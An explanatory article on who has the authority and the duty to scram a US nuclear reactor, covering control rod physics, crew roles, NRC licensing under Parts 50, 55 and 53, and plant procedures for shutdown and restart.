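# Nuclear reactor operators' authority and duty to scram, and whether AI operators could hold a similar duty

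## What is a scram, and who works in a reactor control room?

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Control rods move into the core within seconds and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so the reaction dies away. A person can start a scram by hand, or equipment can start one automatically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and the people who operate them, gives "reactor trip" as a synonym in its glossary entry *Scram*.

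The origin of the word "scram" is uncertain. According to a popular story, the physicist Enrico Fermi coined it as an acronym for "safety control rod axe man". The axe man was Norman Hilberry, whose job at the first sustained chain reaction, in Chicago on December 2, 1942, was to cut a rope and drop a backup rod into the pile if the reaction got out of control. The NRC treats the acronym as a legend in *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth*.

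The NRC counted 94 commercial power reactors at 54 sites in the United States, before the planned restart of several closed plants. Of these, 63 are pressurized water reactors, which keep the water that cools the core under enough pressure to stop it from boiling and make steam in a second water circuit. The other 31 are boiling water reactors, where steam forms in the reactor vessel and goes straight to the turbine.

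### How the rods stop the reaction

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, two or three new neutrons fly out, and some of them split more nuclei. Engineers track this process using the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, usually written *k*. The reactor's power is steady when *k* = 1, rises when *k* is above 1, and falls when *k* is below 1.

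Control rods lower *k* because they contain elements that readily absorb neutrons, such as silver, indium, cadmium, boron or hafnium, leaving fewer neutrons to carry on the reaction. Some reactors have separate safety rods for fast shutdown. In others, as the U.S. Department of Energy explains in *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, the same rods move slowly to adjust power and quickly to scram. A rod has its greatest effect near the middle of the core, where neutrons are densest, so it has much of its effect before it is fully inserted. Most of the fission power disappears within seconds. A small remainder fades over the following minutes because some fission fragments release their neutrons late.

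In a pressurized water reactor, the rods hang above the core in electrically powered grippers and fall when the current is cut. *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2021), the NRC's template for the operating limits of one common family of these plants, limits the fall to 2.2 seconds, a figure in brackets that each plant replaces with its own. The time runs from when the gripper voltage begins to decay until the rod enters the narrow section at the bottom that slows its landing.

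Boiling water reactors have their rods underneath, so hydraulic pistons have to drive them upward. At Pilgrim, a now-closed boiling water reactor in Massachusetts, the NRC required each rod to go from fully withdrawn to almost fully inserted in less than seven seconds.

### Why a scrammed reactor still needs cooling

After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive fragments left by fission keep decaying and warming the core. The control rods cannot stop this decay heat. The U.S. Department of Energy, in *Decay Heat* (1992), puts it at roughly 7 percent of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. It then declines much more slowly and remains significant for weeks or months. The decline slows because the core holds hundreds of different radioactive substances, and the short-lived ones decay first.

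Even these small percentages of a reactor's power amount to a lot of heat. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70 megawatts just after a scram and about 10 megawatts a day later. Ten megawatts can boil away more than four kilograms of water every second, and a large commercial reactor runs at around three times the power in this example. Without adequate cooling, the fuel overheats and eventually melts.

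In March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal means of removing heat. Automatic equipment scrammed the reactor within seconds of the accident's start, as designed. According to an account published by Taylor & Francis, decay heat kept raising the temperature and pressure even after the scram. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting radioactive cooling water pour out of the system. It took another 16 hours to bring the plant to a safe state, and by then part of the core had melted.

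### Scram and controlled shutdown

Most problems that require a plant to shut down do not require a scram. Operators can instead lower the power of the reactor and turbine in stages, so that the metal cools evenly and grid managers have time to find replacement supply.

The NRC's template for Westinghouse plants shows the usual pace of a required shutdown. If a plant no longer meets one of its operating limits and the prescribed remedies have failed or none exist, the crew must begin to act within one hour. The reactor must be in hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still hot, within seven hours; in hot shutdown, at a lower temperature, within 13 hours; and in cold shutdown, with the coolant below its ordinary boiling point, within 37 hours. Some limits have their own deadlines. Even when a control rod becomes inoperable, the crew has one hour to confirm that the remaining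 rods could still hold the reactor shut down (or to start adding boron, a neutron absorber, to the coolant) and six hours to reach hot standby.

A scram takes the reactor to roughly that first stage in seconds, removing the largest source of heat in the plant. The rest of the cooldown is slow with or without a scram.

### The crew

The people who do this work belong to shift crews, and a crew is on duty at all times. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for the agency's inspectors and examiners, describes a typical crew. Job titles vary between companies much more than the crew structure does.

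Two reactor operators usually work the panels. One is the operator at the controls, who watches the instruments and makes routine adjustments to power, pressure and water level. This operator may not leave the controls area until another operator has taken over, and company rules commonly restrict phone and internet use there. Plants often mark the area with a barrier or a differently coloured carpet, and anyone else needs the operator's permission to enter.

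The second is the balance-of-plant operator. "Balance of plant" is the industry's name for the equipment outside the reactor, such as the turbine and its pumps, but the job covers more than that equipment. This operator runs the periodic equipment tests, works through the written procedure when an unexpected alarm sounds, and generally takes on whatever would distract the colleague at the controls.

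Both report to the unit supervisor, a senior operator who commands that one reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* describes the agency's two classes of personal licence. A reactor operator may handle the controls, and a senior operator may also direct those who do. The unit supervisor reports to the shift manager, another senior operator, who is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant. On a Sunday night, the shift manager is the company's most senior representative on site. If an accident begins, the shift manager declares the emergency and directs the response until a designated manager arrives and takes over.

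The shift technical advisor is outside this chain. Regulators created the post after Three Mile Island so that every shift would include someone with expertise in reactor physics and in how heat moves through the plant. The advisor gives the crew an independent assessment when something abnormal happens. The job does not require a licence, though many companies fill it with a senior operator.

Outside the control room, non-licensed operators walk the plant, read local gauges and work equipment by hand. The NRC's example roster for a plant with a single operating reactor has twelve people on each shift: six non-licensed operators, two panel operators, the unit supervisor, the shift manager, the technical advisor and a fire brigade leader. The law requires at least two senior operators and two reactor operators for one running unit, with at least one senior operator and one other licensed person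 in the control room at all times.

Reactor operation is a small profession in the United States. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* page, last updated in June 2025, reports about 3,600 active licence holders at power reactors, or roughly 38 per reactor. Another 350 or so work at research and test reactors.

In ordinary operation, the chain of command is strict, especially for actions that change the rate of the chain reaction. An operator needs the unit supervisor's approval to move a control rod even a short distance. A second licensed operator should check the action before it happens, and a senior operator must oversee it directly. But the NRC describes company rules under which operators trip the reactor by hand, dropping all the control rods, without asking permission whenever the reactor's safety is in jeopardy.

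### What a scram costs

The most obvious loss is electricity. An average US reactor generates about 23 million kilowatt-hours a day, based on the NRC's national figures. That is roughly what three quarters of a million American homes use, and a plant that is shut down sells none of it. People in the trade call the turbine and generator the "nickel-maker", according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* (2013) by Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

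A scram also wears the plant. Thick metal parts that have been at a steady high temperature for months cool abruptly, which strains them. Designers allow for a limited number of these shocks over a plant's life.

After an unplanned scram, the company that holds the plant's licence, called the facility licensee, has to report it to the NRC. Before restarting the reactor, its staff have to establish what caused the scram and whether every system responded properly. The plant may be off the grid for only a day or two if the cause is obvious and every system worked properly, but it can be off much longer if the scram is hard to explain.

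Xenon buildup can also delay the restart. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. A running reactor destroys xenon about as fast as it forms. After a shutdown, that destruction stops but the iodine keeps decaying, so xenon accumulates. It peaks about 10 or 11 hours after the shutdown and takes about three days to disappear. If the crew cannot compensate by withdrawing the control rods and diluting any boron in the coolant, they have to wait. Engineers call this wait xenon dead time. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that designers normally keep the density of neutrons low enough for a timely restart, so for most commercial plants the delay is an occasional nuisance.

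A large company can absorb all of these costs. But they are certain and immediate, while the accident that a scram might prevent usually looks unlikely when someone has to decide.

### Able, allowed, obliged

It is easy to say that an operator "can" scram the reactor and leave it there. The word covers three separate things.

The ability to scram depends on equipment and skill. The operator needs a switch within reach and has to know when and how to use it, and the rods have to go in, which they do not always do. Lochbaum recounts that at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama, the protection system sent its signal but the rod drive system failed to respond properly. Full shutdown took four attempts over nearly 15 minutes. A rule about who may scram would not have helped that crew, because the problem was in the equipment.

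An operator with authority to scram already has permission to do it, so they do not have to find the unit supervisor first, and a manager who dislikes the result cannot treat the act as insubordination. Someone can be able to scram a reactor without having the authority to do so. A visitor at the panel could operate the switch but would not be allowed to. An operator whose company required a phone call to headquarters before any scram would know how to use the switch and have access to it, but would have to wait for an answer.

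An operator with a duty to scram must do so when defined conditions are met, and holding back is itself a breach. An operator can also have the authority to scram without a duty to. For example, if every reading is within limits but something still looks wrong, the operator may either scram the reactor or keep watching. Talking the problem over for ten minutes in that situation may be poor judgement, but the same delay is a violation if a condition that requires a scram has been met, even if the reactor comes to no harm.

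## Who may scram a reactor, and when must they?

American operators get their authority to scram mainly from their employers' written procedures. These procedures allow operators to scram without asking and require them to scram in certain conditions. Federal regulations restrict who may operate the controls and require each company to have written procedures.

### What the federal rule covers

Every power reactor licence in the United States carries the standard conditions in section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* gives that section as amended in 2008. Its staffing rules are addressed to the company that holds the reactor licence. The company may not let anyone handle the controls without an operator's or senior operator's licence, apart from a few exceptions in Part 55, the rules on personal licences. It must keep a licensed person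 at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Workers may use other equipment that can indirectly change the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at the controls. The company must also name senior operators to direct the rest of the crew.

In section 50.54, the NRC allows only licensed people to operate the controls, including the scram switch, but does not specify whether they need someone's approval before a scram. A company that required a phone call to headquarters before every scram would not obviously break any of the section's conditions.

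One paragraph does require plants that use the NRC's newer earthquake engineering criteria to shut down after a strong enough earthquake. That duty also belongs to the company, and the paragraph does not name a person who must act.

### Emergency departures from the licence

Paragraphs (x) and (y) of the same section cover emergency actions that depart from the licence. Paragraph (x) lets a company take reasonable action that breaks a licence condition or a technical specification, one of the operating limits written into the licence. The action must be immediately needed to protect the public, and there must be no obvious alternative within the licence that would protect people equally well. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The crew does not need the NRC's approval first, but according to the NRC's training manual it must report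 what it did within an hour.

A scram does not need the emergency powers in paragraph (x). Those powers are for actions that the licence forbids, and a scram puts the reactor into a state that the licence already allows. If they were the only basis for scramming, a reactor operator could never do it alone, because only a senior operator or someone higher can approve a departure from the licence.

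The two kinds of decision also move in opposite directions through the chain of command. In 2004 the NRC's staff approved a template for plant security plans from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Under the template, the highest-ranking company official in an emergency needed a senior operator's approval before departing from the licence. Some people in the industry thought this contradicted the NRC's earlier position, and the agency responded with a draft notice for public comment, *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008). The staff wrote that the senior operator is only the lowest rank that may approve a departure. If more senior people are available, the decision passes up to them. They need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement, although a company may choose to require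 that agreement. The staff based this reading on the explanation the Commission gave when it adopted the rule in 1983.

So in an emergency, a manager who is not allowed to operate the controls can still decide to set aside a licence condition. Section 50.54 has a separate paragraph for national security emergencies, in which the "national command authority" sets the objectives and passes them to the company through the Commission.

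Even the most junior licensed person in the control room has the authority to scram the reactor, and keeps it when someone more senior walks in.

### How a voluntary standard became binding

The NRC's quality assurance rules, in Appendix B to Part 50, require in general terms that plants have written procedures for operating safety-related systems. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, gave a more specific list of typical procedures a plant should have in *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (1972), also known as Safety Guide 33. The second item, after security and visitor control, was "Authorities and Responsibilities for Safe Operation and Shutdown".

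That item required companies to write something on the subject but didn't specify what. For the content, the AEC relied partly on a standard that an American Nuclear Society committee was still drafting. The guide is dated November 3, 1972, one day after the draft it endorsed. The finished standard became ANSI N18.7, and later editions are called ANSI/ANS-3.2.

Safety Guide 33 is now Regulatory Guide 1.33. Its third revision, the NRC's *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Operation)* (2013), endorses the standard's 2012 edition. Existing plants may keep using the second revision, which endorsed the 1976 edition. Compliance with the guide is voluntary, and a company can propose another way to meet the regulations. NRC staff are not allowed to tell a company that ignoring the guide is a violation unless the guide is part of the basis for that plant's licence.

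For most plants the obligation comes through the technical specifications, which are part of the licence. The NRC's training manual explains that these require the company to use written procedures for the activities that Regulatory Guide 1.33 covers. A company that had no procedure on shutdown authority, or did not use the one it had, could therefore be in breach of its licence, even though section 50.54 contains no rule on the subject.

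Each company also files a description of its quality assurance programme with the NRC. It can make many changes to that description by itself, but it needs the agency's approval before it reduces its commitments, including dropping one of this kind.

This arrangement grants authority indirectly. Its advantage is that each company can fit the rule to its own crew and job titles. But a member of the public has to find a particular plant's procedure to learn whether an operator there may scram without asking.

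### Two company procedures

One such document is Niagara Mohawk's *Administrative Procedure AP-4.0* (1991), from the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State. Its cover is marked "Technical Specification Required". The procedure set out the duties of each job in the operations department and assigned the duty to shut down the reactor to three ranks.

The station shift supervisor, who ran the shift, had to direct a shutdown "when the safety of the reactor is in jeopardy" or when a reading had passed a setpoint of the reactor protection system without an automatic shutdown following. The chief shift operator and the reactor operator each had a listed duty to shut the reactor down themselves under the same two conditions.

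In ordinary work, the reactor operator needed the chief shift operator's agreement to move controls that directly affect the reactor's power, according to the entry just before this one in the operator's list. The entry on shutting down has no such condition.

Niagara Mohawk involved the plant manager only after an event. The shift supervisor had to tell the manager "at the earliest convenience" about events such as an unscheduled change in the plant's operating condition, an unexpected swing of more than 50 megawatts in output, or any use of the emergency operating procedures.

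The FitzPatrick plant stands next to Nine Mile Point but had a different owner at the time, the New York Power Authority. Its rules are public because of an examination in which NRC inspectors watched crews in a simulator. The inspectors worried that the shift supervisor had too much to do, running the emergency procedures and the emergency plan while trying to keep an overview of the plant. The Authority replied in its *Inspection Report No. 50-333/94-13 Response* (1994) and attached its standing order on who was responsible for what.

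The standing order gave four ranks the duty to shut down the reactor: the shift supervisor, the assistant shift supervisor, the senior nuclear operator and the nuclear control operator. The two conditions matched those at Nine Mile Point almost word for word. Both companies cited the 1982 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.2, and the shared wording almost certainly comes from that standard.

Neither company's lists of duties covered a case where an operator wants to scram and the supervisor says to wait. At FitzPatrick, the control operator's first listed duty was to take direction from the person in command, and the second was to shut down the reactor in the two conditions. The New York Power Authority did not say which duty took priority in a conflict, but the duty to shut down had no exception for contrary orders. The supervisor had the same duty, so a supervisor who held back a required scram would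 have broken the rule as well as asking the operator to break it.

The NRC's training manual describes company rules that let operators do three things without asking: scram the reactor, start emergency safety equipment that should have started automatically, and take over from a faulty automatic controller when there is little time to stabilise the plant.

According to the manual, operators normally need a supervisor's approval before changing the rate of the chain reaction, but not in an emergency, and companies expect all licensed operators to act conservatively in abnormal reactor conditions, up to and including a manual scram. The manual is training material and does not bind the companies, but it is written for the NRC's inspectors and examiners, who give these procedures considerable weight when judging an operator's performance.

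### Where the duty stops and judgement starts

Operators apply the two conditions in the New York procedures in very different ways. For the condition about setpoints, an operator only has to read an instrument. If the water level in a boiling water reactor falls below the point where the protection system should scram the reactor, and the rods stay out, the operator has nothing more to consider and must scram the reactor.

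An operator could still doubt the instrument, so Niagara Mohawk told operators to act on what their instruments and alarms showed unless those had been proved wrong. They were to check a second instrument if there was one and otherwise rely on the one they had. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the reactor running and removes the easiest excuse for delay.

Other procedures add many more fixed conditions. The AEC expected a plant to have between 500 and 1,000 alarms, with a written procedure for every alarm related to safety. Each procedure would normally give the alarm's setpoint and up to five or six corrective actions. Separate procedures would cover emergencies such as a loss of coolant, a stuck control rod or a fire in the control room. Where one of these procedures calls for a scram, the crew has a duty to scram even if nobody in the room thinks the reactor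 is in danger. In the typical practice the NRC describes, operators carry out the steps even if the condition that set off the alarm clears before they get to them.

"Jeopardy" is much less definite, and neither company defined it. (Niagara Mohawk defined only "personnel" and "site" in AP-4.0.) At FitzPatrick, the duty applied "when it is determined" that the reactor's safety was in jeopardy, which leaves open who determines it. The sentence appears separately in the list for each rank, so the natural reading is that each person decides for themselves.

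Operators therefore use their own judgement to decide whether the reactor is in jeopardy, but once they conclude that it is, they must scram it. An operator who is still unsure may keep watching, although the industry's rule of conservative decision-making favours putting the reactor in a known safe condition when in doubt.

This makes the jeopardy condition hard to enforce. An inspector can establish from the plant's records that a pressure passed its setpoint at a certain time and that nobody scrammed the reactor for several minutes. To show that an operator violated the jeopardy condition, the inspector would need evidence of what the operator believed, or an argument about what any competent operator would have believed. The setpoint condition will catch the clearest failures, but the jeopardy condition is meant for situations nobody thought to set a number for, and it depends much more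 on the operator's training and willingness to act.

The NRC's training manual describes how companies handle slower problems, where equipment has degraded but has not reached any threshold in the procedures. A team from operations, engineering and other departments assesses the risk and draws up a plan, which managers in operations or at plant level then approve. The plan calls for extra monitoring and sets interim action levels, which the plant will reach before the threshold in the ordinary procedure. It also states what the crew must do at each level.

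If a small leak is slowly getting worse, the plan can set a leak rate at which the crew must shut down, so that the operator on the night shift doesn't have to decide how much leakage is too much. The team makes that judgement in advance, with more time and expertise than the night crew would have, and the crew then has a duty to act on it. The drawback is that the managers who approve the rate also have to consider the plant's output. The operator still has the authority to scram earlier if the leak behaves in a way the team did not expect.

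### Why restarting is harder

Even within section 50.54, the NRC's basic rule required closer supervision for starting a reactor than for shutting it down, which shows that the regulator worried more about startup. A senior operator could be on call away from the site during normal operation, but had to be at the plant for the initial startup and for recovery from an unplanned shutdown. The rule did not require one to be there for the shutdown itself. Since 1984, stricter staffing rules have required power plants to keep a senior operator in the control room throughout operation.

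The earthquake rule is similar. The company shuts the plant down without waiting for the NRC. Before restarting, it must show the NRC that the earthquake did no functional damage to the features needed for safe operation.

Company rules go further. At Nine Mile Point, the reactor operator who could shut down the plant alone could not start it again, and neither could the shift supervisor. Niagara Mohawk required the plant manager's permission for every startup. After an unscheduled shutdown, the manager had to be satisfied on four points:

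- The station was in a safe condition.
- Staff had found and understood the cause of the shutdown, or the station's review committee had examined the event and authorised a restart.
- Staff had worked out what needed correcting and had corrected it.
- Staff had verified that the automatic safety systems worked as expected.

Georgia Power's *Reactor Trip Review* (1986), a procedure for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, left more to the shift. As soon as practical after a scram, the shift technical advisor filled in an eleven-sheet report. The advisor and the on-shift operations supervisor then reviewed the records together, looking beyond the obvious explanation. They checked for events in the wrong order, equipment that responded badly, unexpected alarms and unusual chemistry or radiation readings.

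They then had to classify the scram as Condition I or Condition II. It was Condition I if the staff knew the cause and had corrected it, and all the safety-related equipment had worked properly. The on-shift supervisor could then authorise a restart. It was Condition II if the cause was unknown or some of the safety equipment had not worked properly, and then only the general manager or the manager's designee could authorise the restart. Both the advisor and the supervisor signed the classification. If they disagreed, the operations superintendent decided.

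An operator who does not understand what the reactor is doing therefore has a good reason to scram it at once, alone. A supervisor at Vogtle who did not understand why the reactor had scrammed, however, lost the authority to restart it, and the decision went to the general manager.

Letting several people stop the reactor independently can reduce the chance that a real problem is missed. Suppose four licensed people are on duty and each would miss a real problem one time in five. If their mistakes were independent, all four would miss it about one time in 600. However, needless scrams would become more likely. If each person had a 1 percent chance of scramming needlessly in some confusing situation, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 4 percent. That is a good trade if a needless scram costs a day or two of electricity sales and failing to scram when necessary could damage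 the core.

The calculation makes real crews look more reliable than they are, though. Four crew members look at the same instruments, have had the same training and take cues from each other, so their mistakes are far from independent. If three of them seem calm, the fourth may well decide that nothing is wrong. Giving everyone the authority to scram helps most when people are prepared to use it even if their colleagues seem unconcerned.

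The restart rules also have a weakness, because Georgia Power let the general manager permit a restart when nobody knew the cause of a scram, provided staff had investigated to "the fullest reasonable extent". The plant's review board had to look at every Condition II report, but could do so after the restart. Sending the decision upwards gives it to someone who has a wider view of the plant but also answers for how much electricity it sells.

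### International guidance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that many countries use when writing their own rules. Its guide on control room work is *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants* (2022). Like the AEC fifty years earlier, the IAEA says the operating company should put lines of authority in writing, so that the people who run the plant understand what they may do and what they are responsible for.

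The IAEA is more direct than the American documents about commercial pressure. It requires each plant to have an operating policy that puts safety first in all aspects of operation, even when safety conflicts with production demands or project schedules. The policy must also promote a questioning attitude and, according to the guide, should encourage a "no blame" culture.

The IAEA uses "shall" for its safety requirements and "should" for the recommendations in its guides, and it only recommends a "no blame" culture. None of these standards is legally binding on a country unless the country adopts them or receives the IAEA's help in running a plant. Authority to scram is less useful to an operator who expects to suffer for using it, so the lack of a binding rule against blame is a significant gap, although a written rule may not be enough to reassure anyone.

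Vogtle's paperwork from 1986 shows one modest approach to the problem. People involved in a scram were to state on a form what they would do differently if it happened again. The main report included a question about whether the operators had handled the event adequately, but Georgia Power told staff to use it to find weaknesses in training and to report individual mistakes separately to the on-shift supervisor or the operations superintendent. An operator could still get into trouble, but the scram record, which Georgia Power kept for the life of the plant, was not supposed to list who had made mistakes.

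The IAEA also notes that some countries license individuals for certain jobs on the shift. Where operators hold no personal licence, their authority to scram has to rest on their employer's rules and the company's obligations to the regulator.

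## What does a personal licence add, and when does the law do without it?

Operators get their authority to scram from their employer's procedures. With a personal licence, the NRC itself also approves a particular person as fit to handle the controls, and it can later withdraw that approval. Since April 2026, the owners of some new kinds of reactor can use operators the NRC has not individually approved, provided their plant would stay safe whatever the operators did or failed to do.

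### Getting a licence

The Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to license the people who operate reactors and to set uniform conditions for licensing them. The conditions for today's plants are in Part 55 of Title 10. eCFR's *Part 55* gives them as of July 2026, in the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

Nobody can apply for a licence without an employer. The company that runs the plant must request the applicant's examination in writing, certify to the NRC that the applicant has completed its training, and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must also have made at least five significant control movements, at the plant or on a simulator, that changed the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction.

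The written examination draws on 14 subjects, including the physics of the chain reaction, how the safety systems can fail, which of their features are automatic or manual, and the plant's emergency procedures. The senior operator's examination adds seven more, including the operating limits in the technical specifications, the reasons for those limits, and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency.

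For the operating test, the applicant walks through the plant with an examiner and then usually works on a simulator that copies that plant's control room. Examiners choose what to test from a list of 13 abilities, such as recognising alarms and acting on them, controlling the reactor in an emergency, and removing decay heat. The last ability on the list is working with the crew in a way that keeps to the company's procedures and the limits in its licence. An applicant who saw the simulated reactor pass a scram setpoint and waited for a colleague to speak first ought to do badly on it.

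The company may write, supervise and grade the written examination if the NRC approves the exam paper. It may also draft the operating test, but the NRC conducts it. An applicant who fails can try again after two months, then after another six months, and after that only every two years.

Applicants also have a medical examination. The NRC must find that their health will not affect their work or cause errors that endanger the public, though it can grant a licence with special conditions if an applicant has a medical problem.

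### Keeping it

A licence lasts for up to six years, but an operator must meet several conditions to keep using it. They must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter in a job that requires the licence. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a colleague's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before taking the controls again. Operators must also have a medical examination every two years, take part in drug and alcohol testing, and report any felony conviction to the NRC within 30 days.

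Operators keep training for as long as they hold a licence. Each requalification programme includes a comprehensive written examination and a yearly operating test, lasts no more than two years, and is followed immediately by the next. In the NRC's standard programme, operators practise a plant shutdown, a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year. At least every two years they practise a reactor trip, the loss of a channel in the protection system, and control rods that will not move. A company can get approval for a different programme based on its own analysis of the job.

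Most of Part 55 therefore concerns the ability to scram. An operator who has never had to scram a real reactor will still have rehearsed it recently. That rehearsal is worth a lot, but it would be worth as much if the company gave the same training to unlicensed operators.

### What an operator can lose

The duties in Part 55 are general, and none is a specific order to scram. Each licence holder must observe all applicable NRC rules, regulations and orders, and the NRC may add conditions to an individual licence.

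The NRC can revoke, suspend or modify an operator's licence if the application contains a false statement, or if the operator uses illegal drugs, refuses drug testing, or breaks the terms of the licence or the NRC's rules. It can also act on "any conduct determined by the Commission to be a hazard to safe operation".

On that broad ground, the NRC could punish an operator who ignored a reactor in "jeopardy" without having to show what the operator believed. It could argue that doing nothing through ten minutes of alarming readings was hazardous conduct. That argument would be harder to make against an operator who scrammed a healthy reactor, because a scram leaves the plant in a state that its licence allows. So, at least on paper, the threat of punishment pushes operators towards scramming.

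The NRC can also go to court for an injunction or to collect a civil penalty. Wilfully violating most of the rules in Part 55, or attempting or conspiring to do so, is a crime. When a licence comes up for renewal, the NRC considers any notices of violation or letters of reprimand in the operator's file. Part 55 lists these powers but doesn't show how readily the NRC uses them against individuals, and operators will probably worry less about a penalty if none of their colleagues has ever received it.

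### Does the licence make the operator independent?

A personal licence arguably helps an operator resist pressure to delay a required scram. The operator can tell the supervisor that the operator's own licence is at stake, which is harder to dismiss than a difference of opinion. A manager who holds no licence cannot lawfully take over the controls. The company also can't quickly replace a stubborn operator, because a successor would need months of training and would have to pass the NRC's examinations for that plant.

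But the same regulations give the employer much control over the licence. It covers a single facility, and the holder cannot transfer it. Under section 55.55, it expires when the operator's employment ends, whereas an airline pilot who resigns keeps the pilot's licence. It also expires if the company determines that the operator "no longer needs to maintain a license". The company does not need the NRC's agreement, and the section does not require it to give a reason.

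Renewal depends on the employer too. The company certifies the operator's medical fitness, states that they have completed their training, and may supply the evidence that they have worked safely. The NRC must also find that the plant still needs the operator.

An operator who moves to another plant needs a new application from the new employer. The NRC can waive the examinations for someone who has worked at a comparable plant in the previous two years, but it may rely on the old employer's certificate as proof that the person did the job well. An operator who left after a quarrel about a scram might not want to depend on that certificate.

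A licensed operator answers to both the NRC and their employer. The NRC can punish a failure to scram, and the employer can end the job, and the licence with it, if it thinks the operator scrams too readily. The employer's power is more immediate, because the operator deals with managers every day and may rarely meet the NRC's enforcement staff. A personal licence gives an operator a good reason to resist pressure, but an operator fired for scramming too readily would have to look outside Part 55 for protection.

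### Plants that do not depend on their operators

Part 55 is written for reactors where operators matter to safety, which include every large reactor now running in the United States. Designers of some smaller reactors say that theirs will need no human help in an accident. Congress told the NRC to write rules that could fit any reactor technology, and the NRC wrote Part 53. According to slides by the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the NRC published Part 53 on March 30, 2026, and it took effect on April 29. Companies can still choose to build under the older rules.

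The NRC divides plants licensed under Part 53 into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facility may need people to act to keep an accident within safe limits, while a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility does not. The NRC decides a plant's class when it approves the operating licence, and treats the plant as interaction-dependent unless the company shows otherwise.

To count as self-reliant, a design has to meet all five of the criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

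- The plant meets the NRC's safety limits, including its limits on radiation doses, without relying on human action to control an accident.
- A systematic assessment of risk shows that the plant can also handle the other events analysed for its licence without human action.
- The designer's allocation of tasks between people and equipment gives no required safety function to people.
- The plant responds to these events using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that would not need manual operation if equipment failed.
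- No human action is important to the plant's "defence in depth", the layers of protection that back each other up.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding because the designer has to show that the operators can't do serious harm, as well as that their help isn't needed. A reactor that could get through an accident by itself would still fail if someone could disable the automatic response by closing the wrong valve. The plant's method of removing decay heat has to meet both requirements too, for example by letting the heat flow out through the surrounding material without pumps.

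One commenter read the draft of the fifth criterion as requiring every layer of protection to work without people, which would be excessive and probably impractical. In its published replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) agreed that this was unnecessary and rewrote the criterion so that people may contribute to a layer as long as their contribution is not important.

The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested that a design should qualify if it needed no operator for seven days, or even 72 hours, and warned that few plants would pass a test with no time limit. The NRC refused to set a limit because a plant that needs someone on the eighth day still relies on people. It wanted proof that the reactor would reach a defined end state without them, however long that took.

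### A licence without an application

Interaction-dependent plants still need individually licensed operators and senior operators. The rules for them, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, resemble Part 55 but are looser in places. They set no fixed number of practice control movements or of shifts per quarter. Each company proposes its own programme for keeping operators in practice, and the NRC approves it. The NRC may also let the company give the whole licensing examination, but it reviews the results before issuing a licence.

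Self-reliant plants use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. A regulator grants a general licence to everyone who fits a description. In eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, the NRC grants one to any individual whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve handling the controls and who observes certain restrictions. These operators do not apply for the licence or receive a letter from the NRC, and the licence ends when they leave that job.

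The company trains and examines these operators. The NRC approves the training and examination programmes in advance and may send someone to watch an examination, but it does not approve each examination paper or decide who passes. The company also proposes how often operators must requalify, and it reports their names to the NRC once a year. Part 53 does not require them to have a medical examination. They are still subject to the bans on illegal drugs and on working while impaired, and they must report a felony conviction.

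Anyone with a general licence may direct other holders, so the legal distinction between operators and senior operators disappears.

The NRC can still suspend an individual's general licence, on much the same grounds as under Part 55. One duty is more explicit than in section 55.53, which lists the standard conditions for existing licences. A generally licensed operator must comply with the operating procedures and with the conditions in the plant's licence. An operator who does not scram when a procedure calls for it has therefore broken a condition of their own licence, and the NRC does not need to argue that the conduct was hazardous.

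### The dispute over the new operators

Supporters of the general licence argue mainly from cost. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, argues in *Part 53* that operator rules written for large plants can become one of the main expenses at small or highly automated ones. That seems right, because a twelve-person shift is a modest cost for a reactor that supplies a city but could make one that supplies a mine too expensive to run.

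The Nuclear Energy Institute supported the general licence too, arguing that no operator's action or credible mistake could affect safety at a plant that met the criteria. But it complained that the savings in paperwork looked small. The NRC replied that companies would avoid medical examinations, licence applications, renewals and advance approval of each examination, and estimated the saving at about $2 million per facility.

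Some commenters wanted the NRC to loosen its requirements further. One thought simulators were an excessive burden for operators who had no safety function, and proposed training these operators under the same rules as other plant staff. Another wanted the NRC to accept a company's own certification of its operators. The NRC rejected both ideas because the Atomic Energy Act requires uniform conditions for licensing operators. It could stop examining individuals, but concluded that it still had to approve the programme that trained them.

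New York State, by contrast, opposed the new class of operator in its comments and wanted its members to hold a licence like other operators' and meet similar medical standards. The NRC answered that these operators do hold a licence, granted by the regulation itself, and that medical standards exist to protect safety functions they do not perform.

The reply about medical standards follows from the five criteria. If nothing an operator does or fails to do can endanger the plant, an operator's heart attack can't endanger it either. But this reasoning depends on the analysis showing that the design meets the criteria, which the company performs and the NRC reviews before the plant starts running. The company must ensure that the design keeps meeting the criteria, but if someone discovers an overlooked weakness ten years later, the plant will be run by operators the NRC never examined.

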